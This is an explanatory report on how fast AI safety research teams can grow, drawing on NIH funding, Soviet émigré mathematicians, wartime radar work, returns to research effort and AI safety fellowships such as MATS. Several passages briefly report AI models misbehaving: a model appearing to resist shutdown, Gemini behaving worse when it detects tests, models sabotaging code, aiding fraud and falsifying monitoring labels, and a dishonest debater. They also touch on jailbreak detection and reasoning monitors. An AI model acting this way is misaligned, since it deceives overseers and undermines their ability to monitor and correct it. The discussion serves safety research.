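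Between 1997 and 2003, NIH increased the number of awards for new projects by 30% and their average value by 59%, before adjusting for inflation. Some of the larger grants presumably paid for more staff, so the 59% increase doesn't measure the effect on pay that Goolsbee found.

It is hard to tell whether the money produced more science. Freeman and Van Reenen cite evidence that the number of biomedical papers from American labs grew at a steady rate after 1999, without a surge. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific articles didn't rise either, although they were receiving more of the country's basic research money.

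Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning had a small effect on output, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. This comparison is better than most because the two groups were almost equally good. But the study covers grants from 1980 to 2000, mostly before the NIH budget doubled, and many of the scientists who missed out could have found money elsewhere.

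Freeman and Van Reenen concluded that NIH would probably have gotten more research by spreading the doubling of its budget over more years. They acknowledged that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that the quality of the papers may have improved.

The boom's effect on careers is clearer. The number of postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) rose quickly, while the number of principal investigators, who run labs, barely changed. Many of the extra postdocs were born abroad, and about half of the foreign-born had earned their doctorates outside the United States. Recruiting abroad let the workforce grow faster than American universities could train people, but mostly at the junior level.

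NIH's budget then stopped growing. By 2007, it was 6.6% lower after inflation than in 2004, and the researchers who had joined during the boom were competing for fewer grants.

| NIH's standard research grants | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from people without a previous grant | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Share that succeeded | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previous grant holders | 16,325 | 19,822 |
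| Share that succeeded | 35.1% | 23.6% |

As their chances of winning grants fell, scientists applied more often, which left them less time for research and for reviewing other people's applications. By 2007, successful projects had needed about two submissions on average. Young researchers' prospects had been getting worse for decades before 1998, so the doubling of NIH's budget didn't cause all their difficulties, but NIH didn't use the extra money to fix them.

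### Why a sudden increase costs more

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the waste with a model that economists use for investment in factories. In this model, the number of researchers this year equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus new recruits. Suppose a team has 100 people and loses 10% of them a year, so it normally hires 10. To reach 200 within a year, it must hire 110. After that, it needs only 20 hires a year to replace those who leave, so hiring falls by more than 80% without any budget cut.

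If the team instead adds 20 people a year for five years, annual hiring never goes above 38. Hiring still falls to 20 at the end, but far fewer recruiters and trainers are no longer needed, and fewer people prepare for jobs that will no longer exist.

Another assumption in the model is that disruption costs rise faster than the number of people hired. If the cost is proportional to the square of annual hiring, hiring 50 people in one year costs 2,500 units, while hiring ten a year for five years costs 500. The square is a convenient assumption, though Freeman and Van Reenen cite several studies in which adjustment costs are higher for R&D than for other investment.

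Growing slowly also delays the work that later hires would do. In the model, gradual growth therefore has the greatest advantage when there is no deadline. A lab that expects dangerous systems within two years might reasonably accept five times the disruption.

Google DeepMind's safety team grew by 39% in 2023, compared with NIH's 12% a year, but a team of a few dozen can recruit from the rest of its field, while NIH was funding a large part of an entire science. The closest parallel is what happens after the rapid growth ends. If a lab doubles its safety team when money is plentiful and then freezes hiring, the new people may find few senior posts open to them.

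### More mathematicians, but few new posts

When the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematics gained experienced people who needed hardly any training. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and had become strong in different fields from Americans. More than 1,000 emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They added only about 1.5% to the number of mathematicians already active there, but they were unusually productive and concentrated in a few fields. In the ten fields where Soviet mathematicians had been most dominant, émigrés soon accounted for about 12% of American papers.

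Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier work matched Soviet interests, then compared how output changed after 1992 for those with high and low overlap. An American whose choice of fields was perfectly correlated with the Soviet pattern published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one with no correlation. That difference is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American published in that time.

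Few people were that exposed. The average correlation among thesis advisers was 0.09, which would imply a loss of only 0.2 papers. Young mathematicians suffered most. Those with high overlap became much more likely to stop publishing, and junior staff were about ten percentage points more likely to change institution if their university hired an émigré.

Borjas and Doran also used each existing American mathematician's earlier record to estimate that, without the émigrés, the group would have published 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published 8,875 a year, and the émigrés added 371. The total of about 9,245 was slightly below the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

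These predictions are rough. The quarter of Americans with the least Soviet-like interests published about 350 more papers a year than predicted, an error larger than the final gap of 236. A second prediction, covering the years to 2008, put the total about 280 papers a year higher than it would have been without the émigrés, but that difference was not statistically significant either. The results are stronger evidence against a large increase in the number of papers than for a decrease.

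Total output may have stayed flat because the number of jobs barely grew. Between the 1990–91 and 1994–95 academic years, the number of full-time mathematics faculty with doctorates at doctorate-granting universities rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, and all refused. With so few new posts, a university that hired an émigré often had one fewer job for someone else.

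Journal pages were limited too. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found that mathematicians with research interests like those of the Soviets lost more output where more émigrés had settled. They also lost more in countries whose mathematicians published mainly in international journals, where they had to compete with Soviet authors living anywhere. The pattern was strong among the ten countries with the most mathematicians but weaker across all 26 in the study.

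Some Americans gained from the émigrés' knowledge. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told *The New York Times* that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years. Émigrés' students published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. Americans who wrote papers with émigrés also avoided the fall in highly cited work among others with similar interests, though the émigrés may have chosen the strongest colleagues.

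The number of research posts barely rose, so the flat total doesn't show that λ is near zero. A lab that creates 50 new posts is in a different position, but a lab with a headcount cap is closer to American mathematics in the 1990s, since each experienced person it recruits may take a job from a junior researcher. The limit on changes to a production model resembles the shortage of journal pages, because extra researchers would compete to get their work included.

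### The price of a change of topic

A lab that can't find enough safety researchers could try to attract scientists from neighbouring subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated what this costs by studying how scientists responded when NIH offered money for research on particular topics. He measured individual choices, so his results don't describe a field growing at a particular speed.

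Scientists needed much more money to change their work even slightly. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million a year for a change that Myers described as "qualitatively small".

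The published study also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants were more productive, so the benefit of attracting better people may more than cover the extra cost.

Newcomers may still do weaker work at first. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their earlier subjects in millions of papers and patents. In nearly all of science, the further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. But some may have changed subject because their old work was going badly, which would make the change look more harmful than it is.

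NIH had to persuade independent scientists to apply, while a lab can offer a salary or reassign people it already employs. An engineer who moves from capabilities research to near-term alignment work may also have little to learn, since they can keep most of their skills. A biologist or philosopher would have more to learn. Many career changers already want to work on AI safety, so a lab may not need to pay them extra to switch.

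### The wartime research effort

The United States expanded research much faster during the Second World War. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, by Gross and Sampat, describes the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a government agency that ran research on weapons, other technologies and medicine. The agency's research helped win the war and later changed civilian life.

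The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, part of the agency's radar programme, opened in late 1940 with a few dozen people and had nearly 4,000 by 1945, so its staff more than doubled each year on average. Many of the first recruits, including the director, Lee DuBridge, were nuclear physicists. They had not specialised in radar, but they knew how to build electronic equipment and lead a research group. The laboratory could therefore start with experienced leaders and add engineers, technicians and junior scientists around them.

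These physicists changed fields without the heavy loss of impact that Hill and colleagues' results might suggest. One likely reason is that radar was so new that few people had worked on it for long. AI safety is also young, so a capable machine learning researcher may not be far behind the existing specialists.

The war removed several obstacles that an AI lab still faces. Scientists had a reason besides pay to join, and much of their ordinary research had stopped, so OSRD did not have to compete with attractive work elsewhere. OSRD also placed contracts with universities and companies that already had buildings, managers and research groups, and the government funded new posts as the work required them. An AI lab has to recruit while capabilities teams are offering many of the same people well-paid and interesting jobs.

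Most of the measured effects are long-term. *America, Jump-Started*, a study of all the inventions that OSRD funded, found that this spending had a lasting influence on American innovation and helped technology clusters form. That is good evidence that rapid expansion can have large and lasting benefits, but it doesn't show how much the thousandth person at the Radiation Laboratory added, or whether slower growth would have achieved more per dollar.

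Radar researchers also had a clear test of success, because a set either detected an aircraft at a given distance or didn't. They started from a working device, the cavity magnetron, a powerful British radio transmitter. Improving a known safeguard and putting it into a product is fairly similar work. Research on how to control systems that don't yet exist has neither a working device to start from nor a clear test, so the wartime effort is weaker evidence of how quickly a lab could expand that part of its team.

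## Are good safety research problems running out?

A lab that can hire, train and organise more safety researchers still needs good problems to give them. The physicists at the Radiation Laboratory had plenty, because their new kind of transmitter had many obvious uses. A growing safety team may find that others have already solved the best problems or are working on them, so each new researcher starts on something less promising.

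### Duplication and exhaustion

Researchers who work at the same time may duplicate each other's work, and over the years a field also uses up its easy problems. Charles Jones's growth model gives each effect its own exponent:

new discoveries per year = a × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of past discoveries. Duplication lowers λ, the returns exponent. Exhaustion lowers φ (phi), the other exponent, which is negative if discoveries get harder to find as they accumulate.

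A shortage of good problems makes duplication worse. Suppose a field has 20 equally good problems, and each team picks one at random without knowing what the others chose. Ten teams will cover about eight different problems on average, and 20 teams about 13, so doubling the number of teams increases coverage by only 60%. If the field had 200 good problems, the same doubling would increase coverage by 95%.

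Whether good safety problems run out depends on how much work the whole field has done, not on the size of one team. Fifty people working for ten years use up roughly as many problems as 100 people working for five. A lab that keeps its team small for fear of running out will only delay reaching the hard problems.

### Chips, drugs and patents

The best-known evidence of exhaustion comes from computer chips. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip at a fairly steady pace, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so output per researcher halved roughly every ten years over about four decades. They also found declines in other industries, products and firms.

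Exhaustion may explain only part of the 18-fold increase, because a larger workforce also duplicates more work. If λ was 0.6, 18 times as many researchers had the effect of only 5.7 times as many. Each doubling would then have become 5.7 times as hard, and duplication would account for the rest of the increase.

The size of the decline also depends on how output is measured. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip adds far more transistors today than it did in 1971, so researchers look much less productive when output is measured as percentage growth instead of transistors added. Percentage change may be the right measure for a safety team that has to halve its model's failure rate every year just to keep up with more capable attackers.

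Drug research shows an even steeper decline. According to Scannell, writing for the OECD, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It then rose modestly, partly because companies turned to rarer diseases, where each new drug has fewer eligible patients. Spending is a less reliable measure of effort than headcount, since part of any increase may go to higher pay.

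Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. They tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, which makes it less likely that firms were patenting more trivial ideas. The part of growth that patents didn't account for fell.

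These findings can both be true, because patents and economic growth are different outputs. Similarly, a safety team might write as many good papers per person as ever while each further reduction in risk takes more work.

### How much a newcomer has to learn

Past discoveries also give newcomers more to learn. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argued that people respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. Both responses reduce what one person can achieve alone, and narrow specialists rely more on teams. If safety researchers had more to learn, their teams would therefore grow more slowly and spend more effort on coordination.

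Experimental safety research doesn't seem to have this problem yet. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which people work on a project with a mentor. It doesn't require a doctorate or earlier experience in machine learning, yet more than 65% of the roughly 200 fellows since early 2025 have published their work. Anthropic chooses the fellows carefully and its mentors propose the projects, so this shows that people can quickly learn to carry out such research but leaves open whether they can learn to direct it as quickly.

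Theoretical work requires more preparation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants help from complexity theorists and game theorists, who have already spent years training in other fields.

### What ten times the effort would bring

The philosopher and mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed a simple rule for how fast a field's returns fall. Each doubling of all the work a field has ever done brings about the same benefit, so returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, derives this from four assumptions:

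- The field has many different problems.
- Their difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones.
- No single problem is worth far more than all the others.

Suppose ten problems take one researcher-year each, ten take ten years each and ten take 100 years each, and all 30 are equally valuable. The first ten take 10 researcher-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch brings the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times as much work.

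This holds even if researchers choose problems imperfectly. Cotton-Barratt got roughly the same pattern whether researchers always picked the problem with the best value for the effort, picked the easiest problem, or knew nothing and worked on every problem at once. In the last case, returns fell a little more slowly. In one example with 100 problems, doubling the effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems covering a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

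A tenfold increase in total effort is about 3.3 doublings, so it brings 3.3 times the benefit of one doubling. But hiring ten times as many people doesn't immediately multiply the field's total effort by ten. If the number of technical safety researchers grew by 21% a year from 2010, reaching about 620 in 2025, the field had done roughly 3,000 researcher-years of work by then. The table compares keeping 600 researchers with having 6,000 from that point on. One unit is the benefit of one doubling.

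| Years from now | Benefit with 600 researchers | Benefit with 6,000 researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

Running out of good problems therefore matters least to people who expect dangerous systems soon. Before any losses from training, coordination or duplication, ten times the staff makes six times the progress over one year, but little more than twice the progress over 20 years.

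A single lab's growth does even less to exhaust the supply of good problems. If a lab doubles its team from 50 to 100, it adds 250 researcher-years over five years to the 3,000 the field would have done anyway. The field then does 8.3% more work and makes 5.9% more progress.

How much weight to give these figures depends on the assumptions behind them. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt cites supporting data from drug approvals, industrial costs and the history of research. Moore's law also fits if each doubling of chip density counts as one unit of output. But *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a model in which problems vary over many orders of magnitude largely "assumes the conclusion". The essay derives logarithmic returns another way, by treating research as a search through branching possibilities.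 The number of branches multiplies at every step, so returns are logarithmic if each further step is equally valuable.

The fourth assumption is the most doubtful for AI safety. If one discovery would make advanced AI safe and everything else is minor, returns are close to zero until someone finds it, and then they jump. Cotton-Barratt excludes such cases and warns that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field. AI safety may still be near its beginning.

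### Google DeepMind turns away from a favourite method

Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to name, show how quickly a popular line of research can lose its promise. The main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were once to make the method work on larger models and to understand it better. The team published these goals in informal notes modelled on Anthropic's monthly updates, so two leading labs were investing in the same method.

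Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team, then tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some requests used unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. They compared the method with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples.

The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the researchers find misleading patterns in their data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts.

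Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans. They changed direction because other groups had also found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at detecting concepts, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match them even at spotting misleading patterns in data. That study wasn't fully independent of Smith and colleagues' work, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later reported that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

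Some of this overlap was worthwhile, because one disappointing test might reflect an unsuitable task or a mistake, while several justified moving people to other work. Effort was wasted earlier if many researchers refined the method before anyone had compared it with a simple alternative. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, but they kept using them for some purposes, such as investigating puzzling failures. The team later released a new set of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers.

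The episode is weak evidence that problems are running out, because understanding a model's internals is still an open problem. The team lost confidence in one way of solving it and moved most of its effort to other topics, including probes for Gemini and "model forensics", which means investigating whether a model's suspicious behaviour came from bad intentions. In one case, a model seemed to be protecting itself from being shut down, but the cause was ambiguous instructions. According to Shah and Farquhar, the wider safety team has also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, so it has had no trouble finding projects for people it doesn't employ.

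Still, an extra researcher assigned to improving sparse autoencoders in 2024 probably added much less than the team expected. If a lab doubles its staff and puts everyone on the same method, it wastes twice as much work when that method falls short. It would do better to have a few of the new researchers look for reasons to abandon the method.

### Important or tractable, but seldom both

Shah and Farquhar are more pessimistic about alignment evaluations, which test whether a model has the goals its developers intended. They write that a project in this area is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". AI agents that look for bad behaviour are fairly easy to build, but it is unclear whether they help prevent a catastrophe. A test that could catch a model hiding its intentions would be extremely valuable, but seems very hard to make.

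Researchers in any field would eventually face this choice, since they solve the problems that are both important and tractable first. The remark could therefore mean that such problems are running out, but it could also mean that this area never had many.

The remark also conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's assumption that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If the hard ones are worth more, returns fall more slowly than his rule predicts. Suppose a problem that takes 100 times as much work is worth ten times as much. In the earlier example, the three batches would then be worth about 10, 32 and 100 units instead of 10 each. That would strengthen the case for a much larger effort, as long as extra people can solve the hard problems, some of which may need an idea nobody has had yet.

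Good new ideas seem scarce. When the MATS interviewers asked whether an organisation could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee replied that many "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas. Funders told yams and colleagues that they would rather see more proposals in a few promising directions than many speculative new agendas. The study's examples of established directions are the work of MATS mentors and the topics on which Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had requested proposals.

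Most of these complaints concern proposals from inexperienced people, so they suggest that few newcomers can invent a good research agenda, not that the existing agendas have run out of work. The funders' preference also concentrates people in a few directions, which increases duplication and makes it more likely that another method will attract too many researchers.

### Backlogs and lists of open problems

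The labs seem to have no shortage of things to do. In 2024 they told yams and colleagues that they had a large backlog of experiments, and Rohin Shah said in late 2025 that his team had plenty of ideas. A backlog shows that more people would have something to work on, but a sensible team runs its most promising experiments first, and the remaining ones could be nearly as good or hardly worth doing.

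Public lists of open problems have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* collects suggestions from its alignment researchers, on subjects from monitoring AI agents to removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to pursue many of these directions itself. It is unclear whether those are excellent projects that a larger team would take on at once or the ones Anthropic values least. Anthropic also says that some of the questions about measuring alignment are "vague or ill-defined".

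UK AISI's alignment team went further in May 2025, writing that the field could have ten times as many theorists, all studying existing problems. It added that people could work on most of these problems without waiting for progress on the others. Yet its list had just 14 entries, some very broad, and it warned that many were "not concrete enough to work on yet".

One way to judge such a list is whether anyone will fund the work. UK AISI leads the Alignment Project, a fund that has grown to more than £27 million with backing from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The project deliberately chose research areas it thinks the safety community underrates, which should also reduce duplication. Its funding shows that some backers take the problems seriously, but not that the solutions will be useful.

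A better test is whether other people use the results. Mentors in the Anthropic fellowship have found projects for more than 200 people. One fellow developed a way to block new kinds of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of its safeguards. Other fellows worked on Petri, a tool for automatically testing a model's behaviour, and Google DeepMind later built its testing system, Gram, on top of it. These successes are better evidence than any list of problems that good ones were available, at least for a few hundred newcomers. However, Anthropic has an interest in advertising its best cases and hasn't published how often fellows' work goes unused.

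### Do better models bring new problems?

Solving a problem often creates others. In AI debate, two systems argue about a question so that a less capable judge can find the right answer. A dishonest system can defeat this by splitting an easy question into many hard ones, so its opponent can't tell where the error is. Researchers made progress by having the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true. But their proof required the first system to estimate probabilities accurately too, so UK AISI listed a new problem of whether a less accurate system would be enough.

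More capable models bring problems that nobody could have studied before. Some models can detect when researchers are testing them. Google DeepMind found that this sometimes makes Gemini behave worse, because it treats the test as a challenge to its strategic ability. Future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. In July 2026, Anthropic described cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. Old solutions also become outdated as models improve. Difficult tests of a model's abilities soon become too easy, so researchers have to keep replacing them.

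New models can also make a safety problem easier to solve. When models began to write out their reasoning, many researchers thought it was too unreliable to be useful for safety. Shah and Farquhar's team argued that on difficult tasks a model needs this reasoning to reach the right answer, so a monitor can learn a lot by reading it. Monitoring the reasoning gave labs a fairly simple way to watch for bad behaviour, though it will stop working if models stop reasoning in readable text.

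Nobody has counted how many safety problems appear each year and how many get solved. The rate at which new problems appear matters more than the length of today's lists. If 20 good problems appear each year and each takes five researcher-years to solve, they would keep 100 people busy indefinitely. An existing stock of 200 such problems would occupy another 100 people, but only for ten years.

New problems also tend to start as worrying observations rather than projects a junior researcher can take on. Someone has to decide what to measure and what result would change a lab's plans. UK AISI warns that the most critical problems are hard to identify, so researchers drift towards those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. A lab could therefore have far more problems than people and still have too few well-defined projects, because defining projects takes time from the senior researchers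 who also train newcomers.

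## What have labs and funders done to ease the limits, and did it work?

The most common remedy is the research fellowship. Fellowships bring new people into the field and let employers see them at work, but they use up mentors' time. Labs and funders have also supported researchers outside the labs, drawn on engineers from other teams and tried different ways of testing candidates.

### Anthropic's fellowship

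Anthropic began its fellowship in March 2025 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. In the year before it announced the pilot, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. The fellows were to work for six months, and Anthropic wanted each to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The programme now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people in total.

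When it advertised places for 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time job offer. In the autumn of 2026, it reported that over 65% had published work and that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company to work on safety. The two sets of figures measure different things, so the lower percentages do not necessarily show a decline. Some papers are never published, some people turn down job offers, and recent fellows have had little time to publish.

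If the 35% applies to all 200 fellows, about 70 joined Anthropic. That is a lot for a company with only 40 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount, though that count was narrow.

The fellowship also seems cheap. Each fellow receives $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute, or roughly $127,000 over four months. With 35% joining, Anthropic spends about $360,000 per hire, which is less than four months of its average staff cost per employee. This excludes mentors' time. If each fellow needs two hours of mentoring a week, 200 fellows need about 6,900 hours, which is nearly four years of one person's full-time work, or about 100 hours for each of the 70 hires. Mentors probably spend more time on the hires after the fellowship, because new employees need guidance for years.

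Fellows mostly work with open models and public tools and learn little about Anthropic's own codebase, so the programme helps more with the shortage of researchers than with implementation work. It has also begun to train people for other jobs, and by September 2026 it had tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Future totals may therefore include many people who don't work on safety.

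### MATS

MATS supplies researchers to many employers. It has been taking about 100 fellows twice a year and added a third annual intake in 2026. According to Kidd, each additional fellow costs $40,800, 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, and 10% have founded a safety organisation or team.

The average cost per fellow is probably much higher than the cost of adding one more, because MATS has to pay its permanent staff however many fellows it admits. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and the Good Ventures Foundation. If MATS spent all of that on 200 fellows, each would cost about $104,000, though some of the money may have been for later years.

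An earlier MATS survey, from 2024, produced a similar figure. Of the 72 alumni who replied, 78% were doing alignment work. Those 72 were only 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the others were doing such work. The 78% also includes the 29% who were doing research independently, so it doesn't measure how many found jobs.

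When MATS asked alumni what difference the programme had made, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, a figure that combines weak and strong claims. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. Another result suggests that many alumni would have entered the field anyway: 30% said they would have taken part for nothing, though MATS paid $4,800 a month in 2023.

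MATS also asked its summer 2023 scholars what they might have done without the program. Half said they might have done independent research that summer, 46% might have studied on their own and 41% might have worked at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). The main benefit for many of them may have been entering the field sooner. Kidd says MATS aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. Speed matters most to people who expect dangerous systems soon.

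In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answers among the 123 respondents were better skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Better skills make a researcher more productive. A stronger résumé may only decide which of two equally good applicants gets a job, though a mentor's reference can save employers time.

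### Would the fellows have succeeded anyway?

A programme that accepts few of its applicants can report excellent results even if it teaches nothing. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, and MATS (2026) reports that about 120 received offers. Suppose a tenth of the applicants, or 220 people, would have found work in AI safety without any help. If 96 of the 120 places went to people from that group, MATS could report that 80% of its fellows worked in AI safety even if it had changed no one's career.

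In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. She suggested comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. If the two groups were about equally able, any later difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme.

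MATS has evidence that its narrowly rejected applicants would be a fair comparison group. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application information explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three cohorts, and concluded that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because mentors rate only the people who got in.

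Someone from ML4Good, another training programme, objected that its three best participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing borderline applicants would not measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Kidd opposed a different proposal, to assign places at random, because it would waste volunteer mentors' time and take 6 to 18 months to produce useful results. Thomas-Walters's comparison avoids both problems, since the programmes already have the scores and many outcomes are public. A single programme may be too small to give a clear answer, so several would have to pool their data.

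The answer would greatly affect the cost of each researcher the field gains. This table uses MATS's own figures of $40,800 per additional fellow and 80% working in AI safety.

| Fellows who would have worked in AI safety anyway | Researchers gained per 100 fellows | Cost per researcher gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | $51,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $102,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $204,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $816,000 |

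The $204,000 cost per researcher is about what Anthropic spends on two months of an average employee's work, so a fellowship could be good value even if its effect is fairly small. If each fellow costs $104,000, the cost per researcher rises to $520,000.

The field also gains little if a fellow takes a job that someone equally good would have filled. However, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second-best.

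A lab has less reason than a funder to care whether its fellows learned anything. If Anthropic watches 200 people work for four months and hires the best 70, it has found good researchers, even if they were already good when they arrived. But a funder that wants to increase the total number of safety researchers needs to know whether those 70 would otherwise have joined another safety team.

### More fellows than jobs

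MATS reports that 80% of its fellows go on to work in AI safety, but most fellowships can't match that rate unless the field more than doubles in a year. The spring 2026 review estimates 2,000 to 2,500 fellows, 80% of whom would be at least 1,600 people. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field's entire 2025 workforce at about 1,100.

Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, also suggests that around 80% work in AI safety. But Clay made quick, subjective judgments about who worked in the field, and the data include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field may be less likely to do.

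Job advertisements give a rough idea of how many posts are available. Weronika Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Of these, 1,571 asked for research skills, or about 520 a year. The big AI companies posted 239 of them, or about 80 a year. Overall, there are four or five new fellows for every advertised research job, not counting the experienced people who also apply.

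The real ratio could be lower. Employers fill many jobs without advertising them, they probably advertised more jobs in 2026 than in 2023, and some people complete more than one fellowship. But many of the jobs are out of reach for a recent fellow. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small project that checked eight safety organisations in June 2026, found 69 vacancies, only 6% of which were open to people early in their careers. The eight did not include the big labs.

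Fellowships have eased the shortage of junior researchers but probably worsened the shortage of people to supervise them. MATS also plans a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. It reports that its alumni have started more than 30 organisations and research teams, which create jobs for others. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs one of them, Apollo Research, says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Starting a new organisation is a clearer benefit than helping someone get an existing job, though the organisation also needs senior staff and may hire them away from a lab.

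### Research outside the lab

A lab that can't hire more people can still advise researchers elsewhere. Google DeepMind's safety team advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. In one case, the team did early work on model forensics, then supervised outside researchers to help establish it as a field. Shah and Farquhar don't say how much time the advising took, but it could be modest. At an hour a week for six months each, 70 pieces of work would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly half of one person's working time over two years.

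Mentoring outside researchers gets around a cap on headcount and keeps the lab's own team small enough to coordinate easily. But it still takes up mentors' time, and outside researchers can't add a safeguard to Gemini. Shah and Farquhar's list of the resulting papers shows that the arrangement produces research, but the list doesn't show how much of that research Google has used.

Funders can support outside researchers without using a lab's mentors. The Alignment Project, for example, pays for research in areas such as complexity theory, where many of the best people already have academic jobs and may not want to leave. These researchers can direct their own work, so they need much less guidance than a new fellow. But they may need large grants to change topic, as Myers found with NIH-funded scientists. Theoretical results can take years to affect a model, so it is too early to judge the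 fund by its effect on safety.

Funders are short of staff too. The spring 2026 review cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and that they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Good grantmakers usually need to know the field well to judge proposals, so funders compete with labs for some of the same people. Coefficient Giving tripled its technical safety team in a year and still had trouble finding staff.

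### Engineers from other teams

Fellowships mostly train researchers, but labs often want security or software engineering skills. Of the 645 jobs that Żurek counted at AI companies, 49% called for information security skills, 39% for software engineering and 37% for research (some called for more than one). A large AI company already employs many security specialists and engineers, and can move them to safety projects or have their teams share the work.

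Google has brought staff from other teams into safety work. Its security teams worked with the safety team to build systems that monitor AI agents used inside the company, and other teams developed tests for harmful manipulation and cyberattacks. These people already know Google's systems, so they need less time to get started. The monitors are in use, so this approach has produced a working safeguard as well as research.

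The main drawback is coordination, because more teams have to agree on each change and a safety lead can't easily set priorities for engineers who report to someone else. The arrangement also depends on the company being willing to give up those engineers' time. If a product launch needs them, safety work may have to wait.

### Shorter tests and longer trials

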